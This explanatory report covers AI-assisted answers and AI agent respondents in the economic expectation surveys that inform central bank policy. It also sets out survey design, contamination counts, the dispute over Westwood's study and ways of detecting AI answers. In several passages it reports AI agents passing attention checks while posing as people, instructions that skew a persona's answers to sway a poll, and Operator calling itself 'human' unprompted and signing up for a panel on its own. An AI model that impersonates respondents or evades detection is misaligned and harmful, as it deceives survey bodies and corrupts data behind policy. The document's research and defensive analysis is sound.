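# AI respondents and the reliability of the economic surveys that guide policy

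## The surveys behind economic policy and the two ways AI can enter them

An expectation survey is a repeated survey that asks households or firms what they expect of inflation, income, jobs, sales or prices. Central banks and statistical agencies run some of these surveys and follow others closely, and the results feed into forecasts and interest rate decisions. Most well-known household surveys now use web forms, which language models can fill in. Models can also produce plausible answers without any respondent. AI can therefore enter the figures in two ways. Respondents or fraudsters can secretly have a model answer, or the survey body can openly use a model in place of some or all of the people it would have asked.

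### Why policymakers ask people what they expect

A worker who thinks prices will rise 4% over the coming year will probably push for a bigger raise than one who thinks 2%. A shop owner who expects suppliers to charge more may raise prices before they do, and a family that expects cars to cost more next spring may buy one now. When enough people make choices like these, expected inflation contributes to actual inflation. Armantier, Topa and colleagues (2017), in *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations*, give this as the reason the Federal Reserve Bank of New York started its own survey, and quote Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve: "an essential prerequisite to controlling inflation is to control inflation expectations."

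Official price statistics record past prices, so they can't show what people expect. A survey can, and it can cover several horizons at once. Economists call long-run expectations "anchored" when they stay steady while current prices fluctuate. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026), households expected inflation of 3.9% a year ahead, up from 3.6% the month before and the highest since May 2023. Their five-year expectation stayed at 3%, which is above the Fed's 2% goal but roughly fits the definition of anchored.

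Surveys also measure what people expect about jobs. *Surveys and Alternative Methods of Data Collection* (van der Klaauw, 2025) describes a "job security gap", which is the average chance people give themselves of finding a new job if they lost theirs, minus the average chance they give of losing it. The gap seems to move ahead of the unemployment rate, and it helped economists follow the economy during the government shutdown. In August 2026 the two averages were 45.4% and 13.8%, a gap of 31.6 percentage points, according to the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026).

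These surveys had problems before AI respondents became a concern. The US consumer confidence index rose from 91.9 in October 2026 to 103.3 in November, according to *US Consumer Confidence Surged in November* (2026) from The Conference Board, a business-funded research group. In *US consumer confidence soars with elections in the rearview mirror*, Rugaber (2026) reports that Americans had spent at a solid pace all year while telling surveys they felt gloomy, and that economists now trust such surveys less as a guide to what consumers will do. In November, confidence rose sharply among Democrats and independents but slipped among Republicans. A survey's failure to predict spending is therefore weak evidence of AI contamination, because politics and the memory of high prices can also cause it.

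### Who answers, and how they get in

In a probability panel, the survey body invites people picked at random from a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, says that in its own panel each sampled household had a "known, non-zero probability of selection". Because the probability is known, a statistician can work out how far the sample might be off by chance. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, usually for rewards, and the panel company then picks a mix of members that matches the population on traits such as age and region. The matching corrects the sample on those traits but may leave it badly off on others.

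The University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, which date from 1946, use a probability sample. Michigan draws postal addresses at random from the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its interviewers phoned people until 2024. They stopped because a single completed interview had come to need more than 90 dials and over three hours of an interviewer's time, according to *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* (Hsu, 2024). Sampled households now get a letter with a web address, a PIN and a QR code, according to notes on the *Surveys of Consumers Technical Report* page of Dominic Ricottone's wiki.

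Michigan had run a parallel web survey for seven years before the switch, and the web and phone versions of its main sentiment index had a correlation of 0.97. After the switch, however, van der Klaauw reports a large and continuing shift in who answers, including in their politics. This contributed to a larger fall in sentiment and a larger rise in expected inflation than would otherwise have appeared. Both findings can be right, because the mix of respondents can change even after seven years of closely matching results. The episode is a useful precedent because the published figure moved partly for reasons unrelated to changes in people's views about prices.

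The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE) has been online since it began in 2013. In the design that Armantier and colleagues describe, it borrowed its people from a different survey. The Conference Board posted its confidence questionnaire to random addresses each month, with a question at the end asking whether the person would like to join a paid monthly online survey. The New York Fed invited 300 or so of the willing each month, paid them $15 a survey and kept them for up to twelve months. In 2014, 46% of those it invited never completed a first survey, but 58% of those who did join went on to complete all twelve. Keeping the same people has an advantage: changes from month to month mostly reflect people revising their views, and less the luck of a new draw. (It has a small cost as well. The typical newcomer's inflation forecast moves by about 1.4 points between the first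 survey and the second, probably because answering once makes people think about the subject.)

That description is now out of date in one important respect. In May 2021 the Conference Board moved its survey online and handed it to Toluna, a market-research company with a panel of over 36 million consumers, according to its technical note (The Conference Board, 2021). People sign up to join Toluna's panel, so the confidence index went from a random-address survey to an opt-in one. The FAQ for the New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations* (SCE), updated in January 2025, still sends readers to the 2017 paper for the sample design, so the public account of how the SCE finds its respondents is based on a mail survey that no longer exists.

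The biggest such survey in Europe is the European Central Bank's Consumer Expectations Survey. The ECB piloted it in January 2020 with about 10,000 people in six countries and has since extended it to eleven. The research company Ipsos manages the panel, and the ECB never receives respondents' personal data. The Bank of England has its own survey of the public, the Inflation Attitudes Survey.

Firms answer a different kind of questionnaire. A purchasing managers' index comes from asking the people who buy a company's supplies whether orders, output or prices rose, fell or stayed the same. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel asks finance chiefs and other senior managers for numbers, such as how much they expect to raise prices. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has by far the largest sample and covers sales, jobs and prices over the previous two weeks and the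 next six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the survey's response rate at around 10%.

| Survey | Who answers | How they get in | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Surveys of Consumers | US adults | Random postal addresses | About 1,000 a month (about 420 for the early reading) | University of Michigan |
| Survey of Consumer Expectations | US household heads | Random addresses, by way of another survey (2017 design) | About 1,300 a month | New York Fed |
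| Consumer Confidence Survey | US consumers | Toluna's panel | About 3,000 | Truflation, a data vendor |
| Consumer Expectations Survey | Adults in 11 euro area countries | Panel managed by Ipsos | About 19,000 a month | ECB |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | US employers outside farming | Census Bureau sample in six groups, each asked every 12 weeks | 1.2 million firms sampled | Bonney and colleagues |

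All four household surveys in the table are now web forms that respondents fill in themselves. The surveys moved online for good reasons, mainly falling response rates, but this means no interviewer is there to notice when an answer sounds odd.

### From answers to a published figure

If ten people forecast inflation of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 40 percent, the mean is 6.8 percent, which is higher than nine of the ten forecasts. Survey bodies have several ways of handling extreme answers like the 40.

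- The **median** is the middle answer, here 3.
- A **trimmed mean** drops a fixed share of answers at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end gives about 3.4.
- A **winsorised mean** keeps everyone but pulls the extreme answers in to the nearest value left. The 1 becomes a 2, the 40 becomes a 5, and the average is again 3.4.

The New York Fed reports medians for most questions and never deletes outliers. It uses plain means for questions with answers limited to 0 to 100, such as the chance of losing a job, because no single respondent can move those averages far. The ECB reports medians for inflation and a 2% winsorised mean for most other questions, according to the notes to its September results (ECB, 2025).

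Medians have an awkward habit when people answer in whole numbers, as nearly everyone does. They sit still for months and then jump a full point. Armantier and colleagues get round this by interpolating. For each answer they take the share of people at or below it, minus half the share exactly on it; call that F. If L and H are the neighbouring answers whose F values lie on either side of one half, the median is

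L + (H − L) × (0.5 − F(L)) / (F(H) − F(L)).

Suppose 25% of people answer less than 3, 20% answer exactly 3, and 25% answer exactly 4. The ordinary median is 4. F is 0.35 at 3 and 0.575 at 4, and 0.5 is two thirds of the way between those values, so the published figure is 3.7. Because of this interpolation, the published figure can rise by 0.1 point even when people answer in whole numbers.

Besides a single-number forecast, the SCE asks respondents to assign probabilities that add up to 100% across ranges of possible inflation, from inflation of 12% or more to deflation of 12% or more. Staff fit a curve to each person's answers and take its mean as that person's expected inflation rate. The New York Fed emphasizes the median of those means. Some respondents' single-number forecasts lie in the tails of their own curves.

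This gives two measures of spread. **Disagreement** is the spread across respondents, which the New York Fed measures as the 75th percentile of expectations minus the 25th. In the ten-person example that is 5 minus 2, or 3 points. Central banks read it as a sign of how settled expectations are. **Uncertainty** is the spread within one person's own curve, summarised by the median across people. A country could have low disagreement and high uncertainty if everyone expected about 3% but nobody felt sure of it. Households that feel more uncertain spend a larger share of any extra money they get, according to an October 2025 post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics.

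People with little schooling also answer surveys less often, so the survey body gives each of their answers more weight. In the SCE between 2013 and 2015, respondents with at most a high school education made up 12.3% of the raw sample but 37.2% of the weighted one, matching their share of US household heads, so each counted about three times. In a sample of 1,300, about 160 people would carry more than a third of the total weight, and a few bad answers from them would do more damage than the same number from graduates.

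Surveys that offer only "up", "same" and "down" need a different summary, and the usual one is the **diffusion index**: the share saying "up" plus half the share saying "same". In February 2026, according to *Conference Board Consumer Confidence Index February 2026* (2026), 17.3% of consumers expected their incomes to rise and 12.3% expected them to fall. Counting the other 70.4% as "same", the index would be

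17.3 + ½ × 70.4 = 52.5.

A reading above 50 means more people said "up" than "down". Michigan publishes a similar "net" score, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, which here would be 5. Neither measures the size of a change, so a firm whose sales rose 1% counts the same as one whose sales doubled.

The results therefore depend heavily on who picks "same", and that varies with the form. On Michigan's income question, between 22% and 29% of phone respondents said their income would stay the same, while on the web the share ranged from 18% to 62%. The two series had a correlation of only 0.14, and Hsu tells users to read the trend before and after the switch separately. The SCE leaves out the "same" option on such questions because many people who chose it in testing were thinking of a change of more than half a percent. If the layout of a web page can affect real people's answers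 this much, a model's habits in choosing options might affect the results too.

### Two routes for AI

The first route is hidden from the survey body and takes two forms. An AI-assisted answer comes from a real respondent who wrote or chose it with help from a model, for example by pasting in the question about inflation and copying the reply. An AI agent respondent is a program that fills in the whole survey while passing as a person. In both cases the survey body receives an ordinary-looking row of data and counts and weights it like any other interview. Random invitations by post make it hard for one fraudster to enter a survey many times, but they don't stop an invited person from asking a chatbot.

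*Survey evidence on gen AI and households* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024) found that almost half of SCE respondents had used generative AI in the year to February 2024, and a quarter had used it at least monthly. The share who had used it was 52% among graduates and 32% among everyone else. These figures are nearly three years old and cover any kind of use, not use on surveys. Bonney and colleagues found that about 18% of US firms were using AI in April 2026, and writing or editing was by far the most common task. An office that already drafts its letters with a chatbot might well use it to fill in the Census Bureau's form too, including the questions about the firm's AI use.

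Some help from AI is harmless. An expectation question is meant to measure the belief a person will act on, so it has no right answer to look up. People have always formed their beliefs about prices from newspapers, relatives and the petrol station. Someone who asked a chatbot about inflation last week, believed its answer and will bargain for wages accordingly has a real expectation. The problem arises when a respondent's answer differs from the belief that guides their choices, as when they copy 3% from a chatbot to finish quickly but expect prices to rise much faster. An AI agent that answers as a respondent may have no such belief.

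In the second route, a survey body, or a company selling to one, openly uses a model to answer as if it were a set of people. The result is a synthetic sample, sometimes called a silicon sample. For each simulated respondent, the model is usually told to answer as a persona with traits such as age, income and region. A digital twin is a closer copy, built from one real person's earlier answers. Because everyone knows the answers are artificial, researchers can test how well they match those of real people. This match is called fidelity, and it covers averages, spread, subgroups and changes over time.

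Changes over time are probably the hardest of these, and they are what a monthly survey is meant to measure. In the month before the November 2026 confidence reading, the average US petrol price fell from $4.30 a gallon to $3.61, and an election took place. A model's training data stops at its cut-off date. For a synthetic sample to reflect that month, somebody would have to give it the news and decide which news to include, a choice that human respondents make for themselves.

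The two routes call for different responses, because a survey body can choose not to use synthetic samples but can't simply refuse AI answers it doesn't know about. Hidden AI answers also make synthetic samples harder to check, since the only way to do so is to compare them with a human survey. If some of the people surveyed had a similar model answer for them, the synthetic sample will look more accurate than it is.

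## How respondents hand their answers to AI, and how often

Researchers have used "AI contamination" for behaviour as different as asking a chatbot to tidy up one sentence and running a thousand fake survey accounts. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three cases. A person may get help from a model with some answers, usually the written ones. A person may give the survey link to an AI agent, which fills in the whole form. Or agents may hold panel accounts themselves, accepting invitations and finishing one survey after another with no human involved.

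The distinction matters because a defence against one of these, such as inviting people by post, may do nothing about another. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from a little help to full delegation, which probably matches real behaviour. Someone might answer the first page honestly, get bored halfway and let the software finish. But the motives change along the continuum, from saving effort to making money to influencing the survey's results.

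### Help with some answers

Respondents who hand their answers to AI do so mostly because answering takes effort. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a company that connects researchers with paid survey-takers. The most common reason people gave for using AI was trouble putting their thoughts into words, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). Many also said they used it when the instructions were unclear. Those who never used it tended to say that it would be cheating. Rilla and colleagues also list people who want a translation and people who ask a model how to finish fast or earn the most.

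Some official surveys are required by law, which gives people another motive to hand their answers to AI. In *AI Threats to Official Statistics*, Johnson and Williams (2026) warn that a reluctant respondent could have a model invent every answer just to meet the legal requirement. They add that a dishonest interviewer, sent door to door because too few people replied online, could use the same tools to invent interviews. Rothschild and colleagues' three cases do not include this kind of interviewer fraud. Johnson and Williams do not quantify either risk.

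Respondents have less reason to use this kind of help in expectation surveys than in the academic surveys that Zhang and colleagues had in mind, because typing a number like "3" takes little effort. The most likely exception is the SCE question that asks people to spread 100% across ranges of possible inflation, which is tedious, and hard for anyone who struggles with probabilities. If people use AI in expectation surveys to save effort, that question is a good place to look for it.

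In the Prolific survey, men, Black respondents, Republicans, graduates and newcomers to the platform were more likely to report using AI. The tilt towards graduates is mildly reassuring for the SCE, which gives the most weight per answer to people with little schooling. The tilt towards Republicans is less reassuring, because consumer confidence differs sharply by party, and a model that writes in the neutral tone Zhang and colleagues found would tend to mute one party's views more than the other's.

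### An agent sent to one survey

The best-known demonstration is Westwood's (2025) *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, wrote a program that takes online surveys, using a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) to choose the answers. For each run, the program randomly drew a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and state, in proportions that followed Census estimates. Westwood used a single general prompt of about 500 words to instruct the model to answer as that person and stay consistent with its earlier answers. The prompt contained no guidance on particular questions.

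Westwood then gave 20 attention checks to each of 300 personas, for a total of 6,000 trials. An attention check is a question whose right answer the survey body already knows, such as an instruction to pick the third option, and is meant to catch careless or automated respondents. The program failed ten trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, so at least 290 of the 300 personas passed all 20 checks. Real surveys rarely include that many.

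The answers were also consistent with one another. Reported rent averaged $591 a month for personas in the lowest income bracket and $2,154 in the highest. Personas over 65 had about three children each and spent no time at children's sports events, since the children would have grown up. An analyst screening for contradictions, such as a pensioner with a toddler, would have found none.

Westwood's evidence has two limits. To save time, he generated the 300 sets of answers directly from the model and showed the full process on a live survey page separately. He also never compared the answers with those of a matching human sample. He shows that each row of data could pass for one person's, which is what a fraudster needs, but does not show that a thousand such rows would give the right average rent or expected inflation.

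Money is the obvious motive for having AI answer surveys. Westwood estimates that AI can complete a typical survey for about five cents, while the typical payment is $1.50. The SCE paid $15 in its 2017 design, a much better rate, but a respondent can earn that only once a month for at most a year, so delegating mainly saves time rather than generating profit through scale. For the same reason, Westwood considers samples drawn by address probably immune to manipulation, but he has in mind outsiders trying to get in, not invited respondents who delegate their answers.

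Nobody yet knows how strongly pay affects respondents' use of AI. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial with about 4,000 online respondents. They randomly vary the base payment, the bonus for good performance, the tools that discourage AI use and the penalty for it. Higher pay may attract automated respondents who would not otherwise have come, and bonuses may tempt genuine people to let a model do the work. The design separates these two effects. The trial runs to the end of December 2026 and has no results yet.

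Newer agents have made it easier to hand a survey to AI, but they have done less to raise the pass rate, which was already close to its maximum. Stronger models have long since replaced o4-mini, which dates from 2025. Westwood had to write his own software, and he withheld the part that enters answers into a live survey to prevent misuse. Respondents in 2026 don't need that software. Rilla and colleagues list two browsers with a built-in agent, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Gasior (2026), in *We went looking for survey bots. Here's what we found*, tested three publicly available agents, Claude for Chrome, Manus and Skyvern, on the platform of the survey firm Conjointly. Each could complete an ordinary market research survey, although Conjointly's own checks caught all three.

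An earlier test shows that such an agent needs little instruction. In *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?*, Martherus describes how the polling company Morning Consult had OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, take a survey 100 times in 2025. Asked whether it was a person or an AI, Operator answered "human" every time, though none of the prompts told it to. Once, the testers forgot to include the survey link, and when they came back a few minutes later, the agent was partway through signing up for a well-known online panel.

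### Agents that live in a panel

Earning money month after month is harder for an agent than signing up. It needs an account that survives the panel's identity checks, a believable history, a steady flow of invitations and somewhere to receive payments. Rothschild and colleagues stress that companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each member and compare behaviour across surveys, devices and the whole membership. Passing one survey's attention checks doesn't get an agent past these checks. Westwood's experiment didn't test whether an agent could get past them, and he says an attacker would have to create accounts and then have the panel select them.

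Someone running a thousand accounts could make a living this way, though a single account earns only pocket money at a margin of $1.45 a survey. "Click farms" already do this by hand, with low-paid workers filling in surveys all day, and Gasior reports that they can still compete with language models on cost. He expects that to end as models get cheaper. He also expects the most trouble in samples of experts and specialists, where a completed survey pays best. That is a reason for concern about commercial panels of business executives.

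The other motive is to change a survey's result, and Westwood ran an experiment on this. He asked his 300 personas to name America's main military rival, and 86.3% named China. When he added one sentence forbidding negative answers about China, the share fell to 11.7%. With an instruction to favour the Republican party, 97.3% picked the Republican candidate for president in 2028, compared with 38.3% without it, while the personas' own party labels barely changed. The worry is that a small number of such personas could be mixed in among real people, where they would be less obvious than a whole sample of them. Westwood calculates that a few dozen could reverse the leader in a close election poll.

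In an economic survey, the equivalent instruction might be "expect high inflation". A campaign might want consumer confidence to look bad before an election, and a trader with a position might want a surprise in the next release. Either would have a much better chance of manipulating an index that draws respondents from an opt-in panel, as the US consumer confidence index now does, than one that recruits them from postal addresses. No case has come to light in an economic survey, but one could have gone unnoticed, because the people who count AI agents in panels look for signs of automation and cannot detect motives.

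### What the counts show

About a third of Zhang, Xu and Alvero's respondents (34.3%, according to Westwood) said in 2024 that they had used AI to help with open-ended survey questions. This widely cited figure is the share of people who had ever done so, not the share of answers written with AI's help. About a quarter said they did it sometimes, and fewer than one in ten very often. The sample was also made up of heavy survey-takers: 40% had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours, whereas an SCE respondent takes one a month. On the other hand, the figure may understate current use, because it is two years old and some people will have kept quiet even though the researchers promised that an admission would not affect future work.

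In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of respondents copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers plainly came from a model, including one in which the respondent claimed not to experience confusion the way humans do. But people also copy text to translate it or save a draft, so 45% is closer to an upper limit on AI use than an estimate of it. When the team blocked copying and pasting in the main study, 4.7% tried. Rilla and colleagues also cite an experiment by Veniamin Veselovsky and others in which up to 24% of online workers used a model after the researchers had asked them not to.

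The counts of agents are far lower, and they come from survey companies. Morning Consult searched a month of its own 2025 interviews for the traces Operator had left in the test and found them in about 0.01%. The panel company CloudResearch had earlier announced that it had seen no AI agents in the wild, but *The Bots Have Arrived*, which Robinson wrote for the company, reports that it has since detected some, at under 0.1% of traffic. Most were crude, but a handful were capable and expensive to run, which is odd if the motive was a payment of a dollar or two. Those may have come from people testing the defences or seeking something other than the reward, but Robinson doesn't say.

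Gasior's estimate is the least direct. In March 2026 Conjointly gave 200 American panellists a set of small tasks that people find easy and models find hard, then estimated the probability that each person was a bot. The result depends on the share of bots assumed at the start. The method flagged 8 people when that share was 5% and 16 when it was 25%. Many of those flagged had rushed through the survey, which is more typical of bored humans, and without them Gasior estimates that at most 2% to 3% were bots, and probably less. Conjointly had already removed 109 other respondents for inattention, speeding or unfinished surveys, so the estimate applies to respondents who pass the usual cleaning, not to everyone who enters a survey.

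The largest count comes from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms. The researchers ran an automated check for AI agents on every respondent. It flagged between 11% and 16% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged respondents gave inconsistent answers and showed poor comprehension. When the team had three AI chatbots take the same survey as a benchmark, the chatbots beat the humans on nearly every quality measure, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk are therefore probably old-fashioned scripted bots that click roughly at random.

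The study used participants with high approval ratings, the best-behaved part of each pool, which may make the platforms look better than they are. But its check could also overstate the share of agents. The check had raised no false alarms among 124 human test surveys, which by the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by 124) is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. A flagged share of under 1% could therefore contain no agents at all. Panels that recruit and manage their own members gave better human data than marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers, and this result looks the most solid. The gap was several times larger than any effect of agents or AI help.

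| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in Zulkey | About 800 Prolific users, 2024 | People who say they have used AI on open-ended questions | About a third |
| Rilla and colleagues | One pilot study on Prolific | People who copied or pasted text | 45% |
| Martherus | A month of Morning Consult interviews, 2025 | Interviews with signs of OpenAI's Operator | About 0.01% |
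| Robinson | CloudResearch's traffic | Detected AI agents | Under 0.1% |
| Gasior | 200 US panellists, March 2026 | Possible bots left after quality checks | At most 2–3% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 5,200 respondents, 10 platforms, 2026 | Respondents flagged as agents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |

The rows don't form a trend, because each counts something different, but they do show a very wide gap. About a third of the Prolific users said they had let a model help, while detected agents come to 1% or less outside Mechanical Turk, and to less than 0.1% in two of the counts. For now, human cheating is a larger problem than either agent case. Westwood cites an estimate by the data quality firm Research Defender that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, whether or not AI is involved.

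### The dispute over the evidence

All four agent counts come from companies that sell survey respondents or survey results, and all of them would lose business if buyers believed the panels were full of AI agents. That commercial interest has become part of an argument that ran through 2026. After Westwood's paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Stefan Van der Stigchel and colleagues wrote to the journal to ask whether online behavioural research would suffer the same fate as online survey research. Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied under a title calling the evidence of AI contamination "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues sent PNAS a rebuttal in February, which the journal rejected in May, and they published it themselves.

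One of the rebuttal's five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise it. Gordon is also the lead author of the count on ten platforms. Prolific paid for that study, built the detection tool and employs two of the study's authors. Retraction Watch reports that Westwood declined the company's invitation to collaborate, citing its financial stake in the outcome. He also objects that nobody outside Prolific can check the tool. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who had no part in the study, called it rigorous.

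The rebuttal makes three complaints of unequal merit. The complaint about definitions seems right, because Westwood showed that an agent can answer one survey well, but his paper's title suggests much more. He is more careful in the text than his critics allow, and says outright that he does not think agents dominate online panels.

A second complaint, from Rothschild and colleagues, is that Westwood and Frederick report too high a rate of suspected AI help because they show no sign of having first used the established ways of discouraging it. That is a fair point about typical academic practice. But discouragement lowers the rate and still leaves a good deal of AI use. In the study the rebuttal cites for those methods, by Veselovsky and others, including Gordon and Rothschild, up to 24% of workers continued to use a model after being asked not to.

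Each side can reasonably say that it can't verify the other's work. Rothschild and colleagues write that Westwood withholds his code, but in the October 2025 draft of his paper he offers the code that generates the answers and withholds only the scripts that submit them to a live survey. Westwood and Frederick, by contrast, published neither their questionnaire nor their sampling method, if the rebuttal describes their work correctly. Prolific has not released its checker.

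The companies offer some evidence on how common AI agents are in survey panels, and Westwood offers none. Four firms using unrelated methods all found small numbers, and CloudResearch reported finding agents even though this was against its interest. But a company can count only the agents its tools catch, and the best agents are designed to be the hardest to catch. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

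None of these studies covers the surveys that inform interest rate decisions. No central bank or statistical agency appears to have published a measured rate of AI-assisted answers, or of AI agent respondents, in its own household or business survey. The commercial figures are only a rough guide, since a person who answers one official questionnaire a month differs from a Prolific user who takes several surveys a day. These figures probably overstate how often people use AI help in official surveys, and they could be too high or too low for agents sent by an invited respondent.

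### Firms

In a business survey, an employee answers on the company's behalf. The motives for fraud in household panels mostly do not apply, because an accounts clerk has no reason to submit answers for a thousand fake firms. The questionnaire is still a chore, however, and in some surveys the company is legally required to reply.

An office worker could give a model access to the company's records and ask it to fill in the survey form. This might well improve the answers to factual questions. When the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks' sales, a harried manager answers from memory, while a model that reads the ledger can add up the invoices. But the ledger doesn't contain what the firm expects over the next six months, so the model would most likely extend recent sales or use a general forecast it picked up elsewhere.

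Suppose that, of 100 firms, 30 have had rising sales, 50 steady and 20 falling. The diffusion index for current sales is 30 + ½ × 50 = 55. At 20 of the steady firms, the manager knows a big customer is about to leave. These managers answer "down" when asked about the coming months, so the index of expected sales is 30 + ½ × 30 = 45, which signals a decline. If models drafted all the replies by extending recent sales, the index of expected sales would be 55 too. The survey would look sound, and its answers about current sales would be more accurate than before, but it would no longer be useful to a central bank when the economy is turning, which is when the bank wants it.

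This argument is weaker for large companies. Many of them write down their budgets, hiring plans and planned price rises, and a model with access to those files might report the firm's intentions more accurately than the employee who received the survey. The loss of information would be greater for small firms, whose owners keep their expectations in their heads, and for surveys such as the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which goes to finance chiefs because they know things they have not yet written down.

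Nobody has measured how often respondents hand their answers to AI. AI use in firms sets a loose upper limit, at least for tools the company itself has adopted, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all. That limit is rising, though, and the first visible effect might be a welcome increase in response rates. If a model makes the Census Bureau's form painless, more than the current tenth of firms will reply, but the agency would have some trouble telling whether firms had become more willing to take part or were automating the paperwork.

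### Forming a belief with AI

A household may take its view of inflation from a chatbot, or it may only copy the chatbot's reply into the survey form. In an intermediate case, the survey question prompts someone to ask a chatbot for a number they would never otherwise have looked up. They may sincerely believe the number, but they are no longer typical of households that weren't surveyed. Something like this already happens without AI, since new members of the SCE panel shift their forecasts between their first and second surveys. Easy access to a chatbot could make the shift larger.

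Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, studied people who use AI to help them think about the economy, rather than to fill in a form. In July 2026 they recruited about 4,000 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. One read a figure for actual past inflation. Another talked for up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone again about their beliefs and spending plans, and how they would divide a hypothetical windfall. The inflation figure changes people's expectations and the conversation changes the advice they have, so random assignment lets the researchers see how the advice affects people with similar expectations.

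Most people asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversation barely changed how uncertain people were, how they explained rising prices, or how well they understood economic concepts. It did change how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Gorodnichenko and Heil take this as a sign that many households have a view about inflation but don't know how to act on it.

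For a central bank, this is a different problem from delegated answers, and it could arise even in a survey with no contaminated answers. Economists usually reason that people spend sooner when they expect higher inflation, but advice to cut back works against this. If enough households take such advice, a rise in expected inflation could come with a smaller increase in spending than it did ten years ago, or with a decrease, even though the survey measured expectations correctly. Stricter checks on respondents would not help, because only data on what people later spend would show the change.

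AI use could also have distorted the trial's results. Its participants came from Prolific, where a third of users had once admitted to using AI help on surveys, and nothing stopped members of the control group from consulting a chatbot. If they did, the measured effect of the conversation would be too small. Agents would be a worse problem because they could make the effect too large. In another of Westwood's tests, the model read a well-known experiment on whether Americans would support attacking a democracy or a non-democracy, and in most trials it guessed what the researchers hoped to find. It then produced a 34-point gap between the two, compared with 9 points among human respondents in an earlier replication. At the agent rates that Gordon and colleagues found outside Mechanical Turk, this would barely change the results from a sample of 4,000, but economists who run experiments inside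 surveys have reason to watch those rates.

Another trial, *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, tests whether a chatbot can change the expectations themselves. It began in June 2026 and is due to finish at the end of December. A chatbot tells roughly 3,000 Americans on Prolific that Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Federal Reserve, leans towards either higher or lower interest rates.

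## Detecting answers written by AI

Every count of AI respondents depends on the detection tool used, and the tools check quite different things. Some test whether the respondent gets a question right. Others examine the wording of written answers, how the text was entered, the browser and device, or patterns across many completed surveys. Most can detect either a person who copies from a chatbot or an AI agent that fills in the whole form, but not both.

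### Questions designed to trip up a machine

Westwood's agent passed nearly all of its attention checks because language models read all the text they are given. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, found that far weaker software passes too. They built a mock survey and ran three small, freely downloadable models through it 600 times on a single computer in about three hours. Every completed run passed the attention checks, including a check about pictures, although none of the models could process images.

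The models worked from the page's code. Web developers usually attach descriptions and file names to pictures, partly so that blind people can use screen readers, and these revealed the answers. When Panda and colleagues replaced them with meaningless labels, scores on the picture questions fell towards 50%, the score expected from guessing between two pictures. They then tested three models that do process images. Two never finished the survey, but the third usually passed the picture-based attention check even after the change. Replacing the labels therefore works best against the weakest models. It would also shut out blind respondents, which a public survey body could hardly accept.

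Prolific gave one survey to 125 people and to five AI agents, each of which took it 25 times (Gordon 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Visual illusions chosen to fool image-reading models caught every agent, but 29% of the people also failed them. Ordinary attention checks caught 32% of the agent runs, mostly those of an agent Prolific had built itself, and 14% of the people failed them.

Some traps exist only in a page's code and don't show on the screen, so whoever responds to one is probably a program. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, included several of these among eighteen checks in a short survey about AI. They tested nine agent configurations, each a model plus the software that operates the browser for it. They ran each configuration 40 times in early 2026 and compared the results with those of 3,242 Americans recruited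 through Prolific. An invisible tick-box caught 59% of the agent runs, including at least one from every configuration. Of six invisible instructions, one caught every run of five configurations and no runs of the other four. The other five instructions together caught one run.

Researchers can also ask respondents whether they used AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, had three commercial browser agents (Claude, Gemini and Perplexity) attempt a survey 270 times. Gemini refused all 90 attempts because the consent form called for genuine human responses. The other two completed the survey 63 times, and in 61 of those the agent reported at the end that it had used AI. The agents refused more often when prompted to avoid detection. Claude refused every time the survey opened with a page asking respondents not to use AI.

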